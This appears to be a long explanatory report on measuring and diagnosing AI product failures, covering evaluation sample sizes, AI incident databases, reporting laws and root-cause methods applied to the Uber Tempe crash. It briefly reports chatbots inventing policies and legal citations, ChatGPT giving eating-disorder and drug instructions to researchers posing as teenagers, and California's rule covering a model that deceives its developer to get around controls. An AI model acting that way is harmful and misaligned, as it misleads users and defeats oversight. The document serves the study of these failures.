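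The choice of tasks and settings can decide a test's result. One way of speeding up the model lowered scores on a seven-point scale by 0.7 points for English prose and 2.5 points for multi-step mathematics, where correct answers fell from 19 of 27 to 6. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), a small model trained on harmful medical advice seemed unaffected when it reasoned before answering, even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model behaved worse as the share of harmful examples rose. A team that tests only the default setting could miss a failure that some of its users regularly see.

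After releasing the length limit for Claude Code, Anthropic ran an ablation and found a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. When a team runs many evaluations, one score may well fall by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop, but Anthropic did not say how many tasks the evaluation contained.

### How many tasks it takes

Suppose a chatbot completes 80% of its tasks and a change lowers this to 77%. By the usual standard, a test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and should detect a real fall 80% of the time (its power). If each version gets its own set of independent tasks, the number of tasks per version is roughly

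*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80% standards. With rates of 0.80 and 0.77, the formula gives about 2,900 tasks. An evaluation with 500 tasks could reliably detect only falls of about 7.5 points or more. Related tasks also provide less information than independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the margin of error on one reading test.

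A rare fault is much harder to detect. If a bug ruins 0.8% of requests and doesn't affect the rest, the average success rate falls from 80% to 79.36%. Detecting that 0.64-point fall takes about 62,000 tasks per version. Anthropic's misrouted requests got worse answers, but not necessarily useless ones, so its average probably fell by even less. The table compares testing all traffic with testing the affected route against a healthy one. The success rates are invented.

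| Requests affected | Their success rate | Fall in the overall average | Tasks per version, all traffic | Tasks per route, after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 80% to 0% | 0.64 points | 62,000 | under 10 |
| 0.8% | 80% to 60% | 0.16 points | 980,000 | 80 |
| 16% | 80% to 0% | 12.8 points | 180 | under 10 |
| 100% | 80% to 77% | 3 points | 2,900 | 2,900 |

Averaging in unaffected requests makes a fault harder to detect. If the fault affects one request in 125, the average falls only 1/125 as much as the score on the affected route. The number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so the team needs roughly 125², or about 16,000, times as many tasks to detect the fall in the average as to detect it on the affected route.

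Splitting avoids most of this work, even if a team cannot send test requests down a chosen route. In the second row, 10,000 ordinary requests would include about 80 from the bad route, which is enough if the logs record each request's route and the team can judge whether the request succeeded. But splitting does not help with a fault that affects everyone equally, as in the last row, or with one that depends on something the logs do not record.

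Checking more groups creates more chances for a false alarm. A team that checks 20 unaffected groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent fault. Setting a stricter threshold or rechecking any suspicious group with new requests reduces this risk. Model rankings have the same problem. When *evalci* (2026) corrected for the number of comparisons in one public ranking, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer statistically significant.

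A team can also use fewer tasks by pairing, or giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some tasks being hard for both versions. In Miller's worked example, 969 paired questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference if scores do not vary between runs. When they do vary, averaging several answers to each question reduces that variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference on a 164-question coding test from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

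Results can vary a lot by chance. In Kaplan's study of speed-ups, two runs of the same unmodified model agreed on only 31 of 40 difficult problems. With that much disagreement and one answer per task, a paired test would need about 2,000 tasks to detect the fall from 80% to 77%, and about 43,000 to detect a bug that ruins 0.8% of requests. A team that tested the bad route separately could find the same bug with fewer than ten tasks.

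## Looking up earlier cases in incident databases

A team that can reproduce a failure can also check whether another company has had the same one. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) argued that companies kept repeating mistakes because nobody had collected the earlier ones in a form that developers could search. A few people kept lists in online documents, but developers would have had to read through them link by link. McGregor presented the AI Incident Database (AIID) as an alternative, modelled on aviation's accident records and the software industry's shared, numbered catalogue of security flaws.

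In one of McGregor's examples, the manager of a video recommender for children could find the case of YouTube Kids recommending inappropriate videos, and add requirements to prevent it. In another, a social network about to launch automatic translation could find the case of a status update that said "good morning" but was mistranslated as "attack them", which led to the user's arrest. McGregor wrote that no technique could rule out such errors at the time, but the network could at least label the text as a machine translation. The paper does not measure how often companies repeat mistakes, or whether knowing about earlier cases helps them stop.

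### Where the records come from

Anyone can submit a report to the AIID, usually a news article. Editors then decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires an alleged harm or near harm that probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI system. A wrong answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't qualify. The refund chatbot's false promises would therefore enter the AIID only after one had harmed a customer and someone had published an account of it.

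The editors of AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also compile their database by hand from public sources, and they include controversies as well as incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies more on software for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the monitor uses language models to sort events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news.

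MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and adds labels for risk, severity and cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the causal labels cover who or what was responsible, whether the incident was intentional, and when it happened. A team could not tell from these labels whether to suspect a reward signal or a bug in the serving software.

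The AIID figure in the table comes from the MIT tracker, as cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The AIAAIC and OECD figures are the numbers of entries that Popchanovska and colleagues imported for their study of responses. The same event can appear in several collections, so adding their sizes could count it more than once.

| Collection | Who or what selects the cases | Size |
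|---|---|---|
| AIID | Editors, from public submissions | 1,366 incidents with 5,499 reports (March 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Editors, partly from public submissions | 1,478 entries |
| OECD monitor | Language models, from world news | 7,027 entries |
| MIT tracker | The AIID's editors | The AIID's incidents, with new labels |

### Searching for a match

Before creating a record, the AIID's editors search for companies, product names, locations, the names of court cases and distinctive phrases. A developer can do the same. If the search tool compares meaning, it probably also helps to describe the failure in full sentences. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tests software that matches new reports to existing AIID incidents. Using descriptions as well as titles improved the software's ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points. But the task was to match reports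 of the same event, which is easier than finding a similar failure at a different company.

The closest match for the refund chatbot is the Air Canada case. The airline's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which was against the airline's policy. Popchanovska and colleagues trace what followed through three entries. The airline admitted that the chatbot had been misleading and said it would update the chatbot, but did not give the refund. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

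The furniture shop's team would learn from this that the shop might have to honour its chatbot's promises, which is a good reason to pass refund questions to staff at once. But they wouldn't find out why Air Canada's chatbot made its mistake. The mistake could have come from old transcripts, an outdated page or a mix-up of two policies, and each would need a different fix.

Records from engineers are more useful for diagnosis. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) collected 150 failures of systems with at least two AI components, and included only cases with a documented root-cause analysis. The public postmortems and issue trackers of open-source projects supplied 97 cases, and anonymous companies supplied 53. Only 31 of the failures occurred in text generation. The others occurred in retrieving documents, using tools, coordinating steps or connecting components, and included faults such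 as endless retries. Systems with many parts have more connections that can break, so these proportions may not apply to simpler products. Still, a team whose chatbot depends on open-source software should search that software's issue tracker as well as the news.

The AIID has tried to add technical causes to its records. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which experts record a system's goal, its methods and the likely technical causes of its failure, marking each as "known" or "potential". At the time, 188 of more than 750 incidents had these labels. Other researchers have used language models to build fault trees, which are diagrams of possible causes, from incident reports. A team can use a "potential" cause as a hypothesis to test on its own product, but not as a diagnosis.

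### When two incidents count as a repeat

A popular product can fail in the same way thousands of times. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced the term "variant" for an incident that has the same causative factors as a known one, similar harms and the same AI system. They hoped to gather variants into large sets of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use as tests. The 2026 guide still requires the same system, but the causes and harms need only be "substantially similar".

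This definition makes variants unsuitable for testing McGregor's original claim. If one company's chatbot invents a refund policy and another company's chatbot does the same a year later, the second incident is not a variant of the first, even though it is the kind of repeat that a shared memory was supposed to prevent.

Editors also have to know what caused each incident before they can compare causes. Paeth and colleagues give the example of Tesla crashes and errors, which can involve sudden braking on a motorway or a misread traffic signal. Reports often lack the technical details needed to tell these failures apart, and investigators may announce a single inquiry into a dozen crashes.

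Each collection also has its own rules for counting. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, gathered 602 candidate records about AI agents from 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487. They count a campaign with many victims as one record. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. If a chatbot made the same false promise to 40 customers, a database might contain one entry or 40, and neither number would show whether the company had tried to fix the chatbot after the first complaint.

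### The kinds of failure that recur

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 AIID incidents with 4,743 reports and identified six typical kinds:

- Harm from the way social media companies select and present content, such as TikTok's feed showing new users false claims about the war in Ukraine.
- Tesla crashes, with 41 incidents in the group where a large technology company both built and ran the system.
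- Failures of language models that other businesses had built into their products.
- Government systems, including seven incidents in which police used ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings.
- Deepfakes that anonymous users shared on social media.
- Scams, 44 in all, almost always with deepfakes.

In the last two, the AI usually did what its user wanted, so a developer would be looking for ways to prevent misuse rather than for a malfunction. The list also depends on who contributes to the database. Almost all the reports are in English, and a few people have submitted hundreds each. Richards and colleagues suspect that the attention to police technology partly reflects the interests of a small team of editors.

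### What the records show about fixes

Since 2023, AIID editors have tagged reports that contain a response, meaning an official public acknowledgement from the company that built or ran the system. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents since then had one. The whole database had 163 tagged reports, covering 48 incidents. The researchers read them and found that only five were official responses that a company had volunteered. Most of the others contained reactions from victims, parents or lawmakers, or quotations that journalists had obtained. In one, the publisher of *Sports Illustrated* blamed a supplier for articles with apparently AI-generated authors.

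The five official responses promised improvement, but gave no details of what the company had learned or would do differently. More detailed responses can omit this too. The AI Incident Database illustrates what it counts as a response with a Facebook report on a manipulation campaign. Facebook listed the 610 accounts, 89 pages and other items it had removed, but did not explain how it would prevent another campaign.

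Most AIID incidents led somebody to do something, but few led the company to publish an official account. Popchanovska and colleagues had a language model read one article for each of 9,705 entries in the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor and list the actions taken after the incident. It found at least one action in 1,136 of the 1,200 AIID entries, or 95%. That share is much higher than the share with an official company account, mostly because the study counted responses by anyone, including lawsuits, police investigations, regulators' orders and announced plans.

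They then classified the responses in 6,893 entries, giving each entry up to five labels. The table shows the lowest and highest share among the three collections.

| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police, regulators or governments | 33.5% to 44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1% to 42.8% |
| Reporting or disclosure of the incident | 29.2% to 42.1% |
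| Restricting the system or its use | 19.5% to 25.2% |
| Compensation and other financial or market measures | 12.6% to 15.8% |
| Training and support for people | 10.8% to 16.5% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3% to 4.4% |

The table probably overstates the role of courts and regulators, because their actions are public, while a company that retrains a model or corrects its data may not announce it. The press also rarely reports silence or delay, so avoidance is probably more common than the last row suggests. Recalls of driverless cars are a better record of fixes because they describe both the defect and its remedy.

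The labels are also approximate. Two people who labelled the same 300 entries chose identical sets of labels for only 81 of them, though the model's labels matched each person's at least as well as the two people's labels matched each other. In one entry, ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man as the killer of two of his sons. The model labelled this as a case in which someone restricted the system, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of a different product, a news summary tool.

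A company can also respond to a failure and later abandon the response. The technology site CNET corrected more than half of its AI-written stories and told staff one January that it would stop using AI to generate articles. By February it was reportedly preparing to start again. Someone who read only the January coverage would have recorded the problem as fixed. This is why Popchanovska and colleagues warn against assuming that a reported response was effective.

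### Invented legal citations

Lawyers who cite court cases invented by AI are one of the best-documented recurring failures. Popchanovska and colleagues follow three examples through five entries.

| Case | AI tool | What the court did | Other reported changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2023: injury claim against an airline | ChatGPT | Fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 | A lawyer pledged to verify ChatGPT's output in future |
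| Utah, 2025: filing prepared by a law clerk | ChatGPT | Ordered the lawyer to pay the other side's fees, refund the client and give $1,000 to a legal charity | The firm dismissed the clerk |
| California, 2025: claim against an insurer | Other AI tools | Struck out the briefs and ordered two firms to pay $31,000 | None |

In all three incidents, a tool cited a court case that did not exist, and a lawyer filed the citation, apparently without looking it up. Both the made-up citation and the lack of checking caused the false filing. The lack of checking recurred in the California case, where the lawyers submitted a revised brief that still contained false citations after the judge had asked them to explain the errors.

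Two incidents involving invented citations may have different technical causes. Research on older models, cited by Popchanovska and colleagues, found false information in 58% to 88% of general-purpose models' answers to questions about US federal cases, and in more than 17% of answers from legal research tools sold by two large publishers. A general chatbot without access to a legal database has to produce citations from its training. A research tool retrieves documents first, so it can also fail by retrieving the wrong documents or misusing the right ones. Connecting the chatbot to a legal database might fix its problem, but would do little for a tool that already has one. Looking up every citation before filing would catch invented cases from both.

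The court cases show that fining some lawyers did not stop others. But none of the five entries reports a change to an AI tool, so we can't tell from these cases whether any AI company tried to fix its tool.

Chatbots that give dangerous health advice may have even less in common. In one AIID incident, mentioned by Richards and colleagues, a helpline chatbot advised people with eating disorders to diet. In a study that Popchanovska and colleagues include, ChatGPT gave detailed instructions on eating disorders and drug use to researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers. Both could appear under the same heading in a database. But the helpline's chatbot served people seeking help with eating disorders, while ChatGPT is a general-purpose product and the researchers were testing its safeguards. A team that copied a fix from one to the other without finding the cause would be guessing that it would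 work.

### Whether developers fail to learn

The number of similar incidents does not establish that developers ignore each other's mistakes. A researcher would have to show that two failures had the same cause, and that the second developer could have known about the first in time to avoid repeating it. Public records seldom contain enough information to show either. They also omit cases where a team read about an earlier failure and avoided it, because there was no incident to report.

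A rising incident count is also weak evidence that AI is failing more often, because use may be growing faster. If incidents double while use grows fivefold, incidents per use fall by 60%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that use of advanced AI is growing substantially faster than recorded incidents. Its incident index mixes actual harms, thwarted misuse and lawsuits, so it supports the conclusion that incidents per use are falling, but not an estimate of how much. The fall also doesn't show that developers learned from past cases, because models may have improved for other reasons.

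Percentages within a database can also mislead. Of the records in Kumar and colleagues' registry in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved actual harm. Leaving out the ten largest sources raised the figure to 40%, because some large sources mostly publish demonstrations by security researchers. Kumar and colleagues therefore say that the registry cannot be used to estimate failure rates or to test whether safety measures work.

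In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on existing AI models, surveyed another 86 practitioners and compared their concerns with 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The developers generally knew what could go wrong, but often did too little about it when preparing a project and choosing a model. Their main difficulty was a lack of concrete guidance.

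This counts somewhat against McGregor's explanation. A longer list of failures will not help much if developers already expect them and don't know what to do about them. But developers can know that chatbots make things up without knowing how a particular company's chatbot came to do so. Gao and colleagues did not test whether a detailed earlier case would have changed anyone's decision.

### What aviation does differently

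Deaths per passenger mile in air travel have fallen 81-fold since 1970, which McGregor attributes partly to shared accident records. Those records contain far more than news reports because specialist investigators examine the flight data, the people involved and the aircraft, then publish their findings. The AIID's editors have no comparable investigators to rely on.

Official investigations have occasionally produced similar detail about AI. Richards and colleagues point to a study of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Transport authorities had published their findings, which allowed the study to identify 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the company's organisation and culture. Investigators may still be unable to explain a failure because, as Paeth and colleagues note, a company may never have logged the necessary information or may have lost it.

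Voluntary aviation reports do not provide failure rates either. NASA, which collects them, merges multiple reports of one event into a single record. Kumar and colleagues note NASA's warning that the reports cannot show how often something happens or whether it is becoming more common. An AI database could therefore be useful without failure rates if it contained investigated causes.

### What companies must report

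Some laws now require companies to report the worst failures to the authorities, and Sidhu and colleagues compare the main ones. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, so near misses do not count. Article 73 gives providers two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases.

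On the European Commission's draft form, a company describes what went wrong and the likely cause. It gives the definitive root cause in a final report, since it may have to file the first report before it has finished its diagnosis. Under Article 73, the provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem.

California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The term covers catastrophic harm, and deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is harmed. New York's RAISE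 Act has adopted the same definition.

SB 53 requires a report to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, but not the cause or any corrective action. Both SB 53 and the EU's law also have a much higher threshold than the AIID. An invented refund policy or a coding assistant that became forgetful for a few weeks would meet neither law's threshold. For failures like these, other developers still depend on what the company chooses to publish.

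## Finding the cause, and how the methods mislead

Public records rarely give the cause of a failure, so a team usually has to find it from its own data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) warns that developers may not use the best available methods to analyse this data, even though they can collect far more of it than outsiders can.

Five whys, fishbone diagrams, fault trees and CAST (a method for analysing accidents from systems engineering) organise what people already know or believe. Bisection and ablation instead test a suspected cause by changing something and checking whether the failure goes away. A diagram can give a team a good list of possible causes, but a diagram full of guesses looks much like one full of established facts.

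### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental automated driving system killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

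| Seconds before impact | System's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
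| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

The system never labelled the pedestrian as a pedestrian. Each time the system changed the label, it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it had no record of the steady movement across the road. Its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber's system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the system was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not to reduce the force of one. Hard braking could no longer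 prevent this collision, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

Uber had already removed two other safeguards. It disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one. A new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events, and using one operator let the company run more cars. According to records, the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

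### Five whys and fishbone diagrams

Five whys comes from Toyota. A team writes down the problem, asks why it happened, then asks why about each answer until it reaches something to fix, usually after about five questions. It needs only people who know the system. Here is one chain for Tempe:

1. Why did the SUV hit the pedestrian? The operator did not brake or steer in time.
2. Why not? The operator was looking down at a phone.
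3. Why? The car rarely needed help, and people who supervise reliable automation tend to stop watching it.
4. Why did nobody intervene? The operator was alone, and supervisors rarely reviewed the camera recordings.
5. Why was the operator alone? Uber had merged two jobs into one.

This chain suggests bringing back the second operator. A team that stopped at the second answer would probably retrain operators or enforce the phone ban more strictly.

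A team that started with the software would get a different chain. The system recognised the danger too late and so did not brake. It was late partly because it kept discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions, so the fix would be to keep them. The NTSB's report does not explain why engineers had designed it that way, so to continue the chain the team would have to investigate further or guess. A third chain, starting with Volvo's brakes, leads to a change of radar frequency. Each chain is accurate but incomplete, and Uber made all three fixes after the crash.

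*The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) gives a similar example from a hospital, where a patient received another patient's medication. One chain of whys leads from an unchecked wristband to a jammed label printer and the printer's poor design. Another leads from two patients with similar names in one room to a shortage of nurses, a norovirus outbreak and a culture of "just get the job done". A tree diagram of the incident has 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors. By Card's count, five whys would identify less than 3% of the possible targets for a fix. That figure gives every factor equal weight. Some surely mattered much more than others, but five whys gives a team no way to tell which.

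Card also rejects the assumption that the last answer is the best place to intervene. A scanner that prevented staff from giving medicine without checking the wristband would probably do more than a better printer to stop the same error.

For a simple fault, such as a wrong date in a system prompt, one chain of whys may be enough. *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022), health service guidance from NHS England and NHS Improvement, recommends the method only for superficial reviews of simple problems and calls it unsuitable as a key technique for investigating incidents in complex systems. Card would keep five whys for teaching but drop it from accident investigation altogether.

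A fishbone diagram lays out several possible causes instead of a single chain. The team writes the failure at the head of a fish's skeleton, labels each large bone with a category, and adds possible causes to the bones. For the refund chatbot, the categories might be training data, reward signal, system prompt, serving software and monitoring. Card lists fishbones among the better alternatives. But the diagram does not show how causes on different bones combine, or which ones have any evidence. The categories also steer the discussion, so if nobody draws a bone for serving software, the team may never consider it.

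### Fault trees

A fault tree shows how causes combine. The failure goes at the top, and the conditions that could produce it go underneath, joined by gates. An AND gate means that every condition below it must hold, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Here is a small tree for Tempe:

- The SUV hits the pedestrian (AND)
  - The pedestrian is crossing in front of the SUV.
  - Uber's system recognises the danger too late.
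  - Volvo's emergency braking does not prevent the collision (OR).
    - Uber has switched it off.
    - It is on but fails.
  - No operator prevents the collision (AND).
    - The operator in the driver's seat looks away or reacts too late.
    - No second operator gives a warning in time.

The top gate of the tree is an AND, so one reliable safeguard would prevent the collision. That suggests switching Volvo's braking back on, which would help even if the software and the operator both failed again.

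Engineers can also assign probabilities to the events in a fault tree. Suppose, using invented figures, that Uber's system recognises a crossing pedestrian too late once in 1,000 crossings, Volvo's braking fails once in ten, and the operator fails once in ten. If the failures are independent, all three coincide once in 100,000 crossings. Switching off Volvo's braking raises that to once in 10,000. If the operator then misses 34% of dangers instead of 10%, the rate rises to about once in 2,900. The 34% is borrowed from the share of time the Tempe operator spent looking down.

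Real failures are often not independent. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing automation failures when the automation rarely fails. Better driving software could therefore make operators less watchful, and a tree that gave the operator a fixed failure rate would not account for that effect.

The failure at the top of the fault tree also affects which causes the team finds. Stopping from 43 mph at the system's maximum braking takes about 27 metres, and a rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts Uber's SUV only about 22 metres from the point of impact when the one-second delay began. Braking at once would not have stopped the SUV in time but would have reduced the speed of the impact, so the delay belongs on a tree for a fatal collision but not on one for the collision itself. The rule against braking hard just to soften a crash also belongs on the tree for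 a fatal collision. If Uber had removed the delay and kept the rule, the system would have sounded its alarm a second earlier and still not braked hard.

A fault tree also includes only the conditions its author thought of. *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot for a fault tree for a system that needs two of its three components to work. Such a system fails when A and B fail, when A and C fail, or when B and C fail. Copilot left out the last pair. An engineer can easily spot that omission in a system this small, but would find it harder in one with 300 components.

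### CAST

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. Software, people or institutions control each process, and an accident happens when together they fail to keep it within safe limits. This can happen even if every component works as designed.

CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, applies the model to an accident. Analysts first define the hazard and the limits that should have prevented it. They then map who or what controlled the process, up to managers and regulators, and ask what each controller did, what information it had and why its decision made sense at the time. Finally, they look for problems across the whole structure, such as missing feedback or safeguards that had weakened over time. This table gives a short version for Tempe,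 using the NTSB's evidence.

| Controller | How control failed | Missing information | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's driving system | Left the emergency to the operator | Whether the operator was watching | Brake without waiting; monitor attention as the car drives |
| Operator | Stopped watching the road | Any alarm before the last 0.2 seconds | A second operator; an alarm for looking away |
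| Uber's managers | Removed safeguards and rarely checked on operators | How often operators looked away | Regular checks; a safety department separate from development |
| State of Arizona | Allowed testing without reviewing safety plans | How Uber would handle inattentive operators | Expert review before testing |

Uber's two decisions look more reasonable separately than together. The delay made some sense if an attentive operator was ready to brake, and using one operator made some sense if the tablet had reduced the work. But the delay depended on the operator's attention, and the staffing change removed the colleague who might have noticed that attention slipping. An investigator using five whys could find either decision, but would probably need a method that examines several controllers together to see how one decision undermined the other.

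CAST takes much more time, and outsiders can rarely get the information it needs. It does not calculate probabilities or rank fixes, and analysts have to decide for themselves how far up the hierarchy to go.

Some of the broader conclusions are hard to test. The NTSB attributed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight of operators to an inadequate safety culture. It had good evidence that Uber lacked a safety division and a formal safety plan. But nobody can rerun the crash with a better culture, and a close examination of any company after a death will probably find gaps. To estimate how much culture contributed, investigators would need to compare Uber with similar companies that had no such crash.

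Not all specialists favour CAST. *Models and methods for collision analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019) compared methods using the Tempe crash and recommended AcciMap together with a map of the people and organisations involved. AcciMap arranges contributing factors in levels, from the equipment up to government.

### Testing the causes of the crash

Some of the suspected causes of the Tempe crash have better support because people tested them. Volvo simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The SUV avoided the collision in 17 and hit the pedestrian at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But the British organisation Thatcham Research also drove a real car of the same model towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the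 car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. Together, these tests are good evidence that switching off the braking was a cause.

Uber ran its own simulation of the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. By the time it resumed road testing that December, Uber had made several changes to the software, including keeping an object's earlier positions when its label changed and allowing for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Because the simulation tested one complete version, it cannot show which change prevented the crash. Uber could have found out by undoing the changes one at a time and rerunning the simulation.

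The operator's role is harder to test. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. In *Death By Uber Part 2*, Green disputes a similar conclusion by the Tempe police, arguing that their visibility test was misguided and that data on ordinary drivers do not apply to someone supervising an automated car. The second objection also weakens the NTSB's estimate, because someone who expects the car to brake may wait before taking over. It does not affect the evidence on Volvo's braking, which needed no action from the operator.

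### Change analysis and bisection

Change analysis compares a case that failed with one that worked and lists the differences, so it needs a good record of both. It is a way to choose what to test. In Tempe, the loss of the second operator stands out as a recent difference, but the comparison cannot establish that a second person would have seen the pedestrian in time.

When the failure began somewhere in a long series of software changes, a team can use bisection to find the responsible change. It first tests the version halfway through the series. If that version fails, the responsible change is in the first half, and if it works, the change is in the second half. The team then tests the middle of the remaining half and repeats this until one change is left. Finding one change among *n* takes about log₂ *n* tests, or about ten for 1,000 changes.

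One wrong test result sends a binary search into the wrong half of the remaining candidates. If each test is right 95% of the time, all the results in a ten-test search are right only 60% of the time. Running each test three times and taking the majority result raises this to 93%. Chatbots need particular care because they fail intermittently. If the refund chatbot makes false promises in 8% of refund chats, a faulty version will pass a check of ten refund chats 43% of the time.

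Bisection finds the change that made the failure appear, which may not be the change that created the fault. In Anthropic's case of faulty word selection, it would have led to the August 26 release, in which engineers removed a workaround. The shortcut that returned wrong results predated the workaround. If two changes cause a failure only in combination, bisection will find whichever came second.

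### Ablation

Ablation, which means removing one component at a time, needs no history. It works well when each cause acts separately, but can mislead when either of two causes could produce most of the failures by itself. The figures below for the refund chatbot are invented.

| Training transcripts | Reward | False promises per 1,000 refund chats |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Customer ratings | 80 |
| Current | Customer ratings | 55 |
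| Old | Matching the shop's policy | 60 |
| Current | Matching the shop's policy | 5 |

Replacing only the transcripts prevents 25 of the 80 false promises, and replacing only the reward prevents 20. Replacing both prevents 75, because either cause alone is enough to produce many of them. A team that only tested the replacements separately might add up the results, conclude that the two causes explain just 45 of the false promises, and start looking for a third.

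The opposite error occurs when a failure needs two causes at once. Removing either one stops the failure, so the team may conclude that the first one it removes is the only cause. The other stays in the product and could combine with a later change to cause another failure.

Testing every combination avoids both errors, but the number of versions doubles with each suspected cause. Five causes need 32 versions, while removing them one at a time needs only six. Testing every combination is practical for lines in a system prompt, as in Anthropic's ablations, but seldom when each version requires retraining a large model. In that case, a team can test a few combinations that it has reason to suspect.

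To find the cause of a failure in a product with several AI components, a team can also swap in a part that it knows to be good. *Compound AI System Reliability* describes a system in which a language model answered users' questions from documents found by a search. A routine job switched the software that converted the documents into searchable numbers, but not the software that converted the questions. The search kept returning documents, most of them irrelevant, and the model wrote fluent but wrong answers from them for nine days before a user's complaint led to an investigation. It would have been easy to blame the model, but retraining it would have fixed nothing. Giving it the right documents by hand would have shown within minutes that the fault was elsewhere.

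### Weak and strong fixes

The term "root cause analysis" covers several of these methods. In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) object to the name because it implies that a failure has one cause, or only a few. The Tempe report shows how singling out one cause can mislead even when the investigation is thorough. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Someone who read only the probable cause would conclude that Uber needed a better operator.

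Safety specialists call a fix weak if it relies on people remembering to act differently, as training, reminders and new policies usually do. Strong fixes, such as a scanner that blocks medication until someone checks the patient's wristband, change the equipment or process so that a mistake is harder to make or does less harm.

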